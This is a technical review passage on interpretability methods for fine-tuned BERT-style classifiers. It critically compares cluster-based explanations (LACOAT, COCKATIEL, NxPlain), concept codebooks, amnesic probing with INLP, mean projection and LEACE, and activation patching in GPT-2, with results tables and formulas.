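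An explanation from layer 12 shows only that the model represents a review much like certain other reviews. ChatGPT may add that the reviews all complain about the acting, but it gets this from reading the sentences. The procedure does not show that the words about acting affected the prediction.

Tagging models don't have this problem, because their output layer uses every word's last vector. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, BERT correctly tags an adverb, and the layer 12 cluster contains other adverbs of degree and frequency. In another, a model tags the adjective "deputy" as a noun, and the cluster mixes nouns with adjectives. The user can see from this mixture that the layer doesn't separate the two categories well in this region, which helps explain the error. However, ChatGPT wrongly described all the words in the cluster as nouns.

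The close match between last-layer clusters and predictions is also less informative than it appears. In a two-class model of the kind Devlin and colleagues describe, with weight vectors w₊ and w₋ for the classes, the prediction is positive exactly when

(w₊ − w₋) · h > 0

where h is the layer 12 vector of [CLS]. Fine-tuning pushes the vectors of positive and negative reviews to opposite sides of this boundary. Vectors that are close together will then usually have the same predicted class. Yu and colleagues take the near-perfect match between salient tokens and predictions at layer 12 as confirmation that their attribution step works, but at that layer the step can only choose [CLS].

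A model might call a review negative whenever it mentions a certain director. Its last layer could still have equally pure clusters and an equally good match, and the five sentences shown to the user might all be complaints about boring films. The user would then see a sensible explanation for a prediction the model made for a bad reason.

In one of the toxicity examples, RoBERTa labelled a friendly comment with religious and cultural terms as toxic, and the comment's cluster contained many insults. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate religion and culture with toxicity. They may be right, but the cluster mainly shows that the model placed the comment among insults, which is close to restating the wrong prediction and so does little to diagnose the error. Replacing the religious terms and checking whether the prediction changes would be a better test.

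### Assigning a token to the right cluster

Late layers also make the third step less reliable. Yu and colleagues tested this step by holding out 10% of the clustered vectors, training the classifier on the rest, and checking how often it predicted the cluster that Ward's method had assigned to each held-out vector. The table shows the percentage of correct first choices and, for BERT on sentiment, how often the correct cluster was among the top five.

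| Layer | BERT, sentiment | BERT, sentiment, top five | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 99.95 | 100 |
| 3 | 98.80 | 100 | 99.44 | 99.85 |
| 6 | 96.44 | 99.89 | 97.35 | 97.76 |
| 8 | 93.26 | 99.67 | 87.42 | 95.27 |
| 9 | 90.42 | 99.20 | 75.38 | 94.54 |
| 10 | 83.09 | 97.75 | 65.84 | 92.67 |
| 11 | 76.84 | 96.01 | 65.91 | 90.86 |
| 12 | 68.24 | 94.24 | 70.83 | 84.19 |

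The perfect score at layer 0 says little in favour of early layers, because the classifier only has to recognise the word.

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to the anisotropy of the upper layers, which they think brings clusters close together. They reasoned that the correct cluster should then still be among the classifier's first few choices, and it was. However, the earlier example of a shared vector showed that anisotropy alone doesn't bring clusters closer together.

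Class alignment is another possible explanation for the drop in accuracy, since the two changes occur in the same layers. In RoBERTa, accuracy drops from 96.13% at layer 7 to 65.84% at layer 10, while the number of class-aligned clusters rises from 58 to 375. In BERT, both changes come later and are more gradual. By layer 12, BERT has 230 negative clusters and 81 positive ones for a task with two classes. If the negative vectors form a few broad regions, Ward's method has to cut these into many pieces, and the classifier has to learn boundaries that may be largely arbitrary. Accuracy falls much less for part-of-speech tagging, which has 44 tags to separate.

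The effect of a wrong assignment on the user depends on which cluster the token is assigned to. If it goes to another negative cluster, the explanation still points to the right class but presents different sentences as relevant. Yu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The 68.24% accuracy covers ordinary words as well as [CLS], although only [CLS] matters for a sentiment explanation at layer 12. The held-out vectors come from sentences used in fine-tuning, so accuracy on new reviews could be lower. Showing the two or three most probable clusters with their probabilities would at least show the uncertainty.

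### How people judged LACOAT

Yu and colleagues had four annotators judge last-layer explanations for 50 predictions, 28 correct and 22 wrong. An appendix gives 100 predictions and three annotators, but the reported answers add up to 50. The table gives the consolidated answers from the published version, using the majority answer for yes-or-no questions and an average for the others. "Text" means ChatGPT's description.

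| Question | Possible answers | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | All | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any relation between the input and the cluster? | Yes / no | 28 / 0 | 20 / 2 | 48 / 2 | 0.35 |
| Does the cluster help you understand why the model made the prediction? | Helps / neutral / hinders | 27 / 1 / 0 | 17 / 5 / 0 | 44 / 6 / 0 | 0.41 |
| Does the text help you understand why? | Helps / neutral / hinders | 16 / 10 / 2 | 1 / 19 / 2 | 17 / 29 / 4 | 0.61 |
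| Does the text describe the cluster accurately? | Yes / no | 17 / 11 | 5 / 17 | 22 / 28 | 0.47 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | Yes / no | 17 / 11 | 6 / 16 | 23 / 27 | 0.80 |

Annotators found the cluster helpful for 88% of the predictions but ChatGPT's description of it helpful for only 34%. They judged more than half of the descriptions inaccurate.

The text was also much less helpful for wrong predictions than for correct ones, helping with just one of the 22 wrong predictions. According to Yu and colleagues, ChatGPT mostly wrote that the sentence and the cluster were unrelated, and most annotators found this a hindrance. The consolidated answers look milder, with 19 neutral and two hindering, perhaps because "helps" and "hinders" average to neutral. A missing relation can be a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong, but ChatGPT didn't present it as a warning.

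Wrong predictions make up 44% of this sample, while the sentiment and tagging models are wrong about 3% to 6% of the time. The combined figures therefore understate how often the text would help in ordinary use. At an error rate of 5%, the same results would mean that the text helps in about 55% of cases instead of 34%.

The high scores for the clusters are harder to interpret. The first question was whether there was any relation, and two negative film reviews nearly always have something in common. The study had no control in which annotators saw a random cluster of the same class. The second question was whether annotators felt they understood the prediction, and an incorrect explanation can also give them that feeling. Agreement on both questions was modest, even though the kappa again compares each annotator with the consolidated answers.

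Yu and colleagues also describe a wrong prediction whose cluster contained mixed opinions, such as "manages to charm" and "never quite lives up to its promise". When they used a program to replace "laughing" with "kidding" in the review, the prediction became correct and the new cluster had a clear sentiment. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which sentiment was correct.) This suggests that a mixed cluster at layer 12 can mark a doubtful prediction. Testing whether it does so reliably would require a count over many predictions, and the model's own class probabilities might identify doubtful predictions just as well with less computation.

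### COCKATIEL's way back to the words

In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) also start from the end of the model, but they trace the result back to the input. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose output stage has a small hidden layer between the [CLS] vector and the class scores. Their method requires non-negative numbers, so they added a function to this hidden layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. COCKATIEL's "last layer" therefore comes after layer 12.

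They collect excerpts, such as sentences of at least six words, from texts to which the model gave the same class. The hidden-layer vectors of these excerpts form the rows of a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that have no negative entries and minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept, which here means a fixed pattern of activity in the hidden layer, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one excerpt. An excerpt can therefore contain several concepts, whereas Ward's method puts each vector in exactly one cluster.

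When excerpts are factorised one class at a time, they all have the same predicted class, so the concepts found in a late layer have to describe differences within that class. For film reviews, the three most important negative concepts were roughly "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring or stupid movie". The researchers chose these names themselves and acknowledge that other people might choose different ones.

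To measure a concept's importance, they randomly weaken the concepts with a set of masks M, feed the altered vectors through the rest of the model, and calculate the total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The index is the share of the variance in the model's output, Y, that remains on average when only concept i's mask can vary. If Y were 3M₁ + M₂ and the two masks were independent with equal variance, the first concept would have an index of 9/10 and the second 1/10. On film reviews, deleting concepts in order of this index changed RoBERTa's output faster than deleting them in random order.

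In the last stage, the researchers remove one word or clause from the input, run the model again, and record how much each concept weakens. A word gets a high score for "boring or stupid movie" if removing it weakens that concept. This links the late representation to particular words, which LACOAT doesn't do at layer 12. The method requires another run of the model for every word, but it doesn't depend on following attention through the layers.

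Jourdan and colleagues also found that a late layer retains information about what a review discusses, as well as its class. They trained RoBERTa to predict only whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, then looked for concepts that matched human annotations of appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score was 47, compared with 40.9 for the best rival method. Using the annotations to pick the best concept for each aspect raises the score somewhat, but the model was never trained on labels for these aspects.

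### Three layers against one

In a second human evaluation, Yu and colleagues compared LACOAT with COCKATIEL and with plain integrated gradients. Four annotators each scored all three explanations for 100 predictions on a scale from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful). On average scores, LACOAT was as good as or better than both other methods for 89% of the predictions. For individual annotators, the figure ranged from 72% to 87%.

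Ties count in LACOAT's favour, so an annotator who scored each explanation at random would still put LACOAT level with or ahead of both alternatives in 14 of 27 cases, or 52%. An annotator who gave everything the same score would do so in every case. The individual results are well above 52%, but they don't show how often LACOAT was strictly better.

The comparison also showed annotators LACOAT's clusters from three layers (0, 6 and 12) but only one layer for each of the other methods, layer 0 for integrated gradients and what Yu and colleagues call layer 12 for COCKATIEL. Yu and colleagues chose layer 0 for integrated gradients because at layer 12 the method would have highlighted only [CLS]. They say they included LACOAT's other layers to give a fuller view of how the prediction develops.

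Both decisions are reasonable if the aim is to present each method at its best. But a user who finds the layer 12 sentences too vague can use the adjectives at layer 6 instead, and the other methods offer no such alternative. The 89% therefore supports LACOAT as a package of three layers, and is weak evidence that clusters explain a prediction better than highlighted words or COCKATIEL's concepts do. To separate the effect of clusters from the effect of showing several layers, one could compare LACOAT at layer 12 alone with COCKATIEL, and give integrated gradients several layers as well. If LACOAT's advantage then disappeared, the study's useful finding would be that people prefer to see more than one layer.

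### Which layer the words and clusters come from

*NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023) presents a web application that also links attribution to clusters. Users upload a model and a text collection, and the application clusters the model's vectors and matches the clusters with linguistic tags and task classes. To explain a single prediction, it uses integrated gradients to find the most important input words and shows the clusters that contain them. In the paper's example, "captures" contributes most to a sentiment prediction, and its cluster consists of positive verbs.

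NxPlain could help expose bias. "Immigrant" might be in a neutral cluster with "resident", or in a hostile one with "alien" and "illegal", and a moderator would want to know which. But the main description of NxPlain doesn't specify which layer the clusters come from, and the answer could easily differ between layers of the same model.

An explanation can also mislead if it combines attribution from one layer with clusters from another. Attribution to the input words shows that "captures" matters at the start of the network. If its cluster comes from layer 12 of a sentence classifier, the cluster describes a vector that has no effect on the prediction. LACOAT avoids this mismatch by calculating attribution separately for each layer and clustering that layer's vectors.

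Sharma and colleagues also combined attribution with clusters for programming-language models, and a user study supported the combination. So the approach seems to help people with tasks other than sentiment and tagging.

### Methods that combine or select layers

Several newer methods address the choice of layer directly. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* that the residual connection copies information from layer to layer, so analyzing one layer misses structure that extends over several. Their method groups the vectors of one layer by what helps predict a later layer, using layers 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa.

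The method learns a codebook, a list of vectors that each represent one group. It slightly adjusts every layer 8 vector, replaces it with one of the nearest codebook vectors, and trains a six-layer network to reconstruct the layer 12 vectors from the result. A good codebook therefore has to preserve some of the distinctions that matter at layer 12, but not all of them, because the network also receives the original layer 8 vectors. Since the salient tokens come from layer 8, ordinary words can still appear in the explanation.

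To test the groups, the researchers removed the direction of the most salient token's group from the layer 8 [CLS] vector and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. The table shows this fall, in per cent, for film-review sentiment. The clustering method comes from LACOAT.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 6.0 | 28.6 |
| Codebook, layer 8 only | 7.6 | 92.8 |
| Codebook, layers 8 and 12 | 35.6 | 93.2 |
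| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 10.6 | 74.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | 43.5 | 50.3 |

Adding layer 12 helped the codebook a lot in BERT but hardly at all in RoBERTa, possibly because the two models differ at layer 8. In Yu and colleagues' counts for the same dataset, 93% of RoBERTa's most salient tokens at layer 8 were already in a cluster that matched the prediction, compared with 4% of BERT's. BERT's layer 8 groups may therefore need the information from layer 12 to follow the class.

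The toxicity results fit this account less well. RoBERTa's layer 8 is class-aligned on that task too, yet adding layer 12 raised the codebook's effect from 1.1% to 32.8%. Clustering had an even larger effect, at 38.3%. Combining layers can help, but the benefit depends on the model and the task.

Garg and colleagues also report that people recovered the model's prediction from the codebook explanations 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clustering. This test is more demanding than asking whether an explanation helps. But if these clusters also came from layer 8, part of the difference may come from the layer. Most of BERT's sentiment clusters are still mixed at that layer, so people could hardly infer the prediction from them, whereas they could infer it from layer 12 clusters almost every time but would learn little about its cause.

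The same caution applies to other evidence in favour of late layers. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from text generators fine-tuned on classification. Recovery accuracy, which reflects how well the extracted concepts preserve the model's classification, fell steadily towards the earlier layers of Pythia-1B. It declined similarly in GPT-J, apart from a small dip in the middle. The concepts in Pythia-1B also tended to be more coherent in the upper layers, though this trend was less regular. Good recovery is easier to achieve close to the output, so the result supports using late layers to reproduce a decision much more than it supports using them to explain one.

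*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) concerns which single layer to use for extracting a concept's direction. In a companion paper, Henry found that the direction is still rotating around the peak layer, where the concept is most clearly separated, and settles only later, at what Henry calls the handoff layer. Extraction at the handoff layer was more precise in 341 of 493 trials (69.2%) across 29 models. The peak layer is therefore not automatically the best one to use, but it was at least as good in nearly a third of the trials, so one would have to measure BERT itself before choosing the handoff layer there.

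Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, change the model so that they don't have to choose one layer. They attach small modules to selected layers of an encoder. Each module converts the token vectors into a few concept values, filters them through learned gates, and pools them into a summary of the layer. The output stage predicts from these summaries, so a user can examine which concepts supported a prediction and at which layers.

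This gives the concepts a direct role in the prediction, which clusters found afterwards may not have. The full vectors still pass from layer to layer without going through the concepts, so not every step of the model is transparent. The modified model's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary ModernBERT on toxicity, but lower than RoBERTa's on a dataset with many fine-grained emotions, especially on rare labels. The method explains the modified model, so it can't be used to explain why an existing BERT classifier made a particular prediction.

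### Choosing a layer for a question

Attribution at layer 0 is the natural choice for finding which input words mattered, because each vector there contains no information from neighbouring tokens. The layer 0 cluster adds little, since it can show that "flat" resembles other adjectives but not how this sentence uses the word.

The middle layers are better suited to explaining how the model interpreted a word in context. In BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, layers 6 to 8 already contain much of the context, most of their clusters don't yet align with a sentiment class, and the classifier still assigns more than 93% of tokens to the right cluster. An explanation from these layers often concerns grammar or topic instead of sentiment. This may disappoint a user who expects a reason for the label, but it can show that the model misinterpreted a word.

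Finding the layer where clusters begin to reflect class more than wording requires comparing all the layers for the model and task being studied, because the layer identified in another study can be the wrong one.

Layer 12 is best for finding training examples that the model treats like a new input. This is useful for checking data as well as models. Yu and colleagues found that many of the model's apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset's labels. For example, one review listed a film's shortcomings but was labelled "positive". Its layer 12 neighbours were critical reviews, which agreed with the model's prediction. For a tagging model, layer 12 can also show which words the model treats like a given word.

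Clusters from any single layer cannot show why the model chose a label, because a late-layer cluster may only reflect the prediction, and an early- or middle-layer cluster may capture information that the model never used. Finding the reason requires changing the words or the vectors and checking whether the prediction changes.

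## Whether the model uses what the clusters show

In a fine-tuned sentence classifier, the layer 12 clusters of an ordinary word like "film" can match the classes perfectly without affecting any prediction, because the output layer receives only the [CLS] vector. The [CLS] vector can also contain information that doesn't affect the prediction. In a two-class model with weight vectors w₊ and w₋, adding a vector v to [CLS] changes the difference between the two class scores by (w₊ − w₋) · v. This is zero for every v perpendicular to w₊ − w₋, and these vectors form a 767-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. A property encoded in that subspace could dominate the [CLS] clusters without changing any predicted label.

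Probes, like clusters, can't show whether a model uses a property it encodes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models whose training task required a property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models whose task didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, so a model can pick up information that its task doesn't require.

### Adding words from class-aligned clusters

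Durrani and colleagues tested their class-aligned clusters by placing words from them at the start of sentences. For a positive cluster C, they took the set S of sentences that the model labelled negative, put each word of C in front of each sentence, and counted how often the label changed to positive:

F(C, S) = Σ γ(w, s) / (|C| × |S|), summed over every word w in C and every sentence s in S

Here γ(w, s) is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. With 50 words and 200 sentences there are 10,000 combinations, so 4,300 changes would give a rate of 43%. The table shows the average rate, in per cent, for the five most effective clusters of each class.

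| Model and task | Change of label | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | Positive to negative | 43.6 | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| BERT, sentiment | Negative to positive | 41.0 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, sentiment | Positive to negative | 42.8 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, sentiment | Negative to positive | 29.7 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| ALBERT, sentiment | Positive to negative | 69.2 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
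| ALBERT, sentiment | Negative to positive | 69.6 | 74.2 | 70.9 |
| BERT, hate speech | Non-toxic to toxic | 65.2 | 41.5 | 59.3 |
| BERT, hate speech | Toxic to non-toxic | 11.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, hate speech | Non-toxic to toxic | 57.7 | 69.0 | 38.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, hate speech | Toxic to non-toxic | 7.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| ALBERT, hate speech | Non-toxic to toxic | 84.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 |
| ALBERT, hate speech | Toxic to non-toxic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

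Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on single words. The rates are high, but they are for the most effective clusters, and a typical class-aligned cluster would presumably have a lower rate.

The study also reports no control with words from neutral clusters, so we can't tell how many labels would change if the added word were "table" or "Tuesday". This matters most for ALBERT on hate speech, where up to 91.5% of the labels changed in one direction and none in the other. This pattern could come from a model that has learned to recognise insults or from one that labels any oddly worded sentence toxic.

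Some of the asymmetry is reasonable. An insult in front of a polite sentence may well make the whole text toxic, whereas a polite word doesn't cancel an insult. In such cases the new label is correct, so the change isn't evidence of fragility.

A neutral control would still not show whether the clusters matter. "Terrible" would probably push a review towards the negative class whether the researcher found it in a layer 12 cluster, a layer 0 cluster or a dictionary. The researcher adds the words to the input, so the choice of layer affects only which words are tried. That may be why BERT's sentiment rates hardly differ between layers 10 and 12. The added word also gets a new vector in its new sentence, and that vector may fall outside the word's original cluster.

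A more direct test would record which cluster the added word joins in each sentence. If labels changed mainly when the word joined a class-aligned cluster, and this held for words like "film" as well as "terrible", the clusters would explain label changes that a list of sentiment words doesn't.

### Subtracting a cluster from the [CLS] vector

Yu and colleagues changed the vectors instead of the words. They took a fine-tuned RoBERTa and averaged the training vectors in each of its layer 12 clusters. For each new input, they found the cluster of the most salient token, subtracted that cluster's average from the [CLS] vector, and passed the result to the output stage for classification. As a control, they subtracted five random vectors of the same length, one at a time, and averaged the results. All figures in the table are percentages.

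| Task | Labels changed, cluster vector | Labels changed, random vectors | Original accuracy | Accuracy, cluster vector | Accuracy, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 43.98 | 0.14 | 96.31 | 55.91 | 96.09 |
| Toxicity | 46.44 | 0.13 | 91.55 | 51.78 | 91.93 |
| Inference | 8.83 | 0.55 | 87.69 | 82.08 | 88.12 |

The percentage of labels that change is more reliable than the accuracies. With random vectors, accuracy on toxicity rises by 0.38 points although only 0.13% of the labels change, which is impossible if both figures come from the same examples. The original accuracies probably come from a larger test set.

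Yu and colleagues take the contrast with random vectors as evidence that the clusters play a crucial role in the model's decisions. But a random vector is a weak control in a space with so many dimensions. In the two-class formula, subtracting v changes the balance of the scores in proportion to the cosine between v and w₊ − w₋. For a random vector with 768 numbers, this cosine is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. The average of a cluster of positive reviews points towards the positive class, so its cosine might be 0.5, and subtracting it would then have about 14 times the effect. (RoBERTa's output stage has an extra hidden layer, so the formula is only approximate here.)

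The control therefore shows that a push of this size has little effect in most directions, but not that the particular cluster matters, because any vector pointing towards the predicted class would have a large effect.

Suppose each [CLS] vector has two numbers, one for class and one for topic, and the output layer uses only the sign of the class number. A cluster of positive reviews about acting averages (4, 3), and a cluster of positive reviews about plot averages (4, −3). A review that praises the acting has the vector (3.5, 3). Subtracting the acting cluster's average gives (−0.5, 0), so the label changes to negative. Subtracting the plot cluster's average gives (−0.5, 6), which also changes the label to negative, even though the review isn't about plot.

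The size of the effect also has a simple explanation. Subtracting a group's average from each of its members leaves class numbers that average zero. About half will be positive and half negative, so in a two-class task about half of the labels should change. The observed 44% and 46% are close to this, which suggests that subtraction removed most of the class information. Subtracting the average of all reviews with the same predicted class might have removed it equally well.

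That would be one stronger control. Another would be to subtract the average of a different cluster of the same class, scaled to the same length. To isolate what is specific to a cluster, one could calculate the difference d between the average vectors of the two classes, remove from the cluster's average m the part that points along d, and subtract only the remainder:

m − (m · d / ‖d‖²) d

If this changed many more labels than an equally long random vector, the cluster would contribute something beyond the class itself.

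The inference result doesn't fit the simple explanation. At layer 12, about 95% of RoBERTa's most salient tokens were in a cluster aligned with the predicted label. With three classes, removing the class information should change about two thirds of the labels, but subtracting the cluster's average changed fewer than 9%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several clusters. Subtracting an average may also be a poor way to remove the class information in this model.

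The choice of layer also limits the test, because at layer 12 only the [CLS] vector determines the label. Subtracting clusters from ordinary words at layers 8 to 11 would reveal more, because it is not known whether the model uses the clusters there.

### Removing a grammatical property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors of pre-trained BERT-base and measured how well the model could still predict words. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, removing it should make the predictions worse.

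To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and deleted the directions that the classifier relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is

h − (w · h) w

which leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. A new classifier can often still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the two steps until a classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

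Deleting so many directions could damage the predictions no matter what they encode, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. As another check, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the output stage to see whether this restored its accuracy.

The table shows their results, in percentages, for layer 12 when the words were visible. The unmodified model predicted about 94% of these words correctly.

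| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet removing this information doesn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected word prediction. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the two phrase properties are better evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee the model uses the information.

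Some of the layer 12 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found match phrase tags, so information that seems to make no difference to the output can still shape the clusters. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, removing the phrase properties did lower accuracy, but only by about 0.8 and 1.5 points. Dalvi and colleagues used the cased version of BERT, while Elazar and colleagues used the uncased one.

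The loss of part-of-speech information affected some words far more than others. With masked words and the 12 broad tags, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to predict content words where the sentence needed function words, such as "rotate" in place of "and". The cluster profiles leave out most of these function words.

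Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and ran the later layers on the altered vectors. For visible words, removing the 12 broad tags did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell about 41 points more than with random removal. Probes could extract these tags with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, so their accuracy was little help in predicting that layer 11 would stand out. For masked words, the tags mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes extracted them accurately only towards the top layers.

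These results don't show exactly where BERT uses parts of speech, because later layers can restore what the researchers removed. When the words were visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal from higher layers. A small effect at layer 3 could therefore mean that layer 3's information is unimportant or that later layers restore it. Layer 11's large effect may arise partly because only one layer remains to restore the information.

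### A more precise removal

INLP often deletes too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and compared INLP with two more precise methods.

Mean projection finds one direction for each label by subtracting the average vector of all other words from the average vector of words with that label. It then deletes all these directions at once. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, it deletes 45 directions, while INLP deletes 765 in this experiment. LEACE is similar but is proven to remove everything a linear classifier could use. The table gives word-prediction accuracy for visible words, in per cent. Each random control deletes as many directions as the method beside it.

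| Property | INLP | Random control | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses them. The original study found a clear effect for the 45 tags, but this repetition with INLP didn't reproduce it. INLP needed more rounds this time, which the researchers attribute to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights.

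BERT uses all three properties, since removing them with mean projection or LEACE lowers accuracy, while random deletion of the same size has almost no effect. But the effect is much smaller than the original study suggested. Removing the 45 tags with mean projection lowers accuracy by 29 points, compared with 82 in that study. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back, accuracy recovered to nearly 97% with both methods. These figures come from a single run, though other runs gave similar results.

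They didn't retest the phrase properties, because the data were unavailable. But INLP's flaw is unlikely to explain their original result, since INLP tends to cause too much damage and here it caused none.

This evidence comes from pre-trained BERT predicting words, so it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned sentiment model uses the grammatical information that remains in its upper layers. Mean projection could answer that. It could also test class-aligned clusters properly, by removing the class direction from the ordinary words at one layer of the fine-tuned model and counting how many labels change.

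### Swapping vectors between sentences

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. A researcher runs a model on two sentences that differ in a controlled way, copies one layer's vectors from the first run into the second, and then runs the remaining layers. If the second run's output moves closer to the first's, the copied vectors carried information that affects the output.

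Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used this technique to test how sentiment passes through the twelve layers of GPT-2, a small text generator. GPT-2 had no sentiment training, so Hatua measured sentiment with a linear probe on the last layer. The probe was 95% accurate. Layer numbers here run from 1 to 12 instead of Hatua's 0 to 11.

Four predictions about lexical sentiment held. Swapping a positive word for a negative one changed the result, and the effect was strongest in layers 1 to 4. The effect was concentrated at the position of the sentiment word. It also varied little between contexts in these early layers, where the measure of variation averaged 0.038, compared with 0.356 in layers 5 to 12.

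Hatua reports that three predictions about context failed in a test on 8,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed in features such as negation, sarcasm or the strength of an adverb.

- Hatua expected the effects of context to peak in layers 5 to 9. Instead, most peaks were at layer 12 or in layers 1 to 3, and none were in layers 5 to 8.
- Different features were supposed to depend on different layers. Nearly all of them depended most on layers 10 to 12. The main exception was subject matter, as when "haunting" praises a horror film but not a romantic comedy, which depended most on layers 3 to 5.
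- The third prediction concerned how widely the effects are spread. Layers 9 to 12 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 5 to 8 for 39% and layers 1 to 4 for 15%.

The third failure depends on how the prediction is worded. In the methods section, the prediction is that effects will be concentrated in certain layers. In the results section, it is that they will be spread out, and the findings contradict only this version.

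The study is also inconsistent about the number of features, giving it as both 14 and 15. It reports that seven of them peak in the early layers, but also that layers 10 to 12 are the three most important for 13 of them. These claims can't both be true if they refer to the same measure.

The more serious problem is that several of the "contextual" tests just swap one sentiment word for another, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". These swaps had their strongest effect at layer 12, whereas similar swaps in the lexical test had theirs in layers 1 to 4. This is probably because Hatua patched different vectors in the two tests. The lexical test patched the vectors at the sentiment word. If the contextual test replaced all of a layer's vectors, patching layer 12 would replace nearly everything the probe receives, so almost any feature would peak late. The study therefore supports early detection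 of sentiment words reasonably well, but its support for late integration of context is much weaker. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses sentiment to predict the next word, because it measures only the effect on a probe's output.

The lexical result agrees with the clusters in BERT's early layers, but the contextual result is hard to transfer to BERT. GPT-2's attention covers only earlier words, so in "The food was good until they changed the chef", the words after "good" can't change its vector at any layer. They can affect the sentiment only through their own vectors, whereas BERT can use them to adjust the vector for "good" from layer 1 onwards. A fine-tuned BERT also has a [CLS] token trained to collect class information. Hatua calls for the same tests on BERT and RoBERTa before anyone treats the two stages as general.

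In a fine-tuned BERT classifier, patching could test whether the predicted label depends on the vectors of the ordinary words or on that of [CLS]. At layer 12, replacing every ordinary word's vector with those from a review of the opposite class would never change the label, while replacing the [CLS] vector would change it whenever the model labels the two reviews differently. Repeating both swaps at each lower layer would show where the label stops depending on the ordinary words and starts depending on [CLS]. If this shift happened around layer 10, it would support the idea that [CLS] accounts for most of the jump that Yu and colleagues found there.
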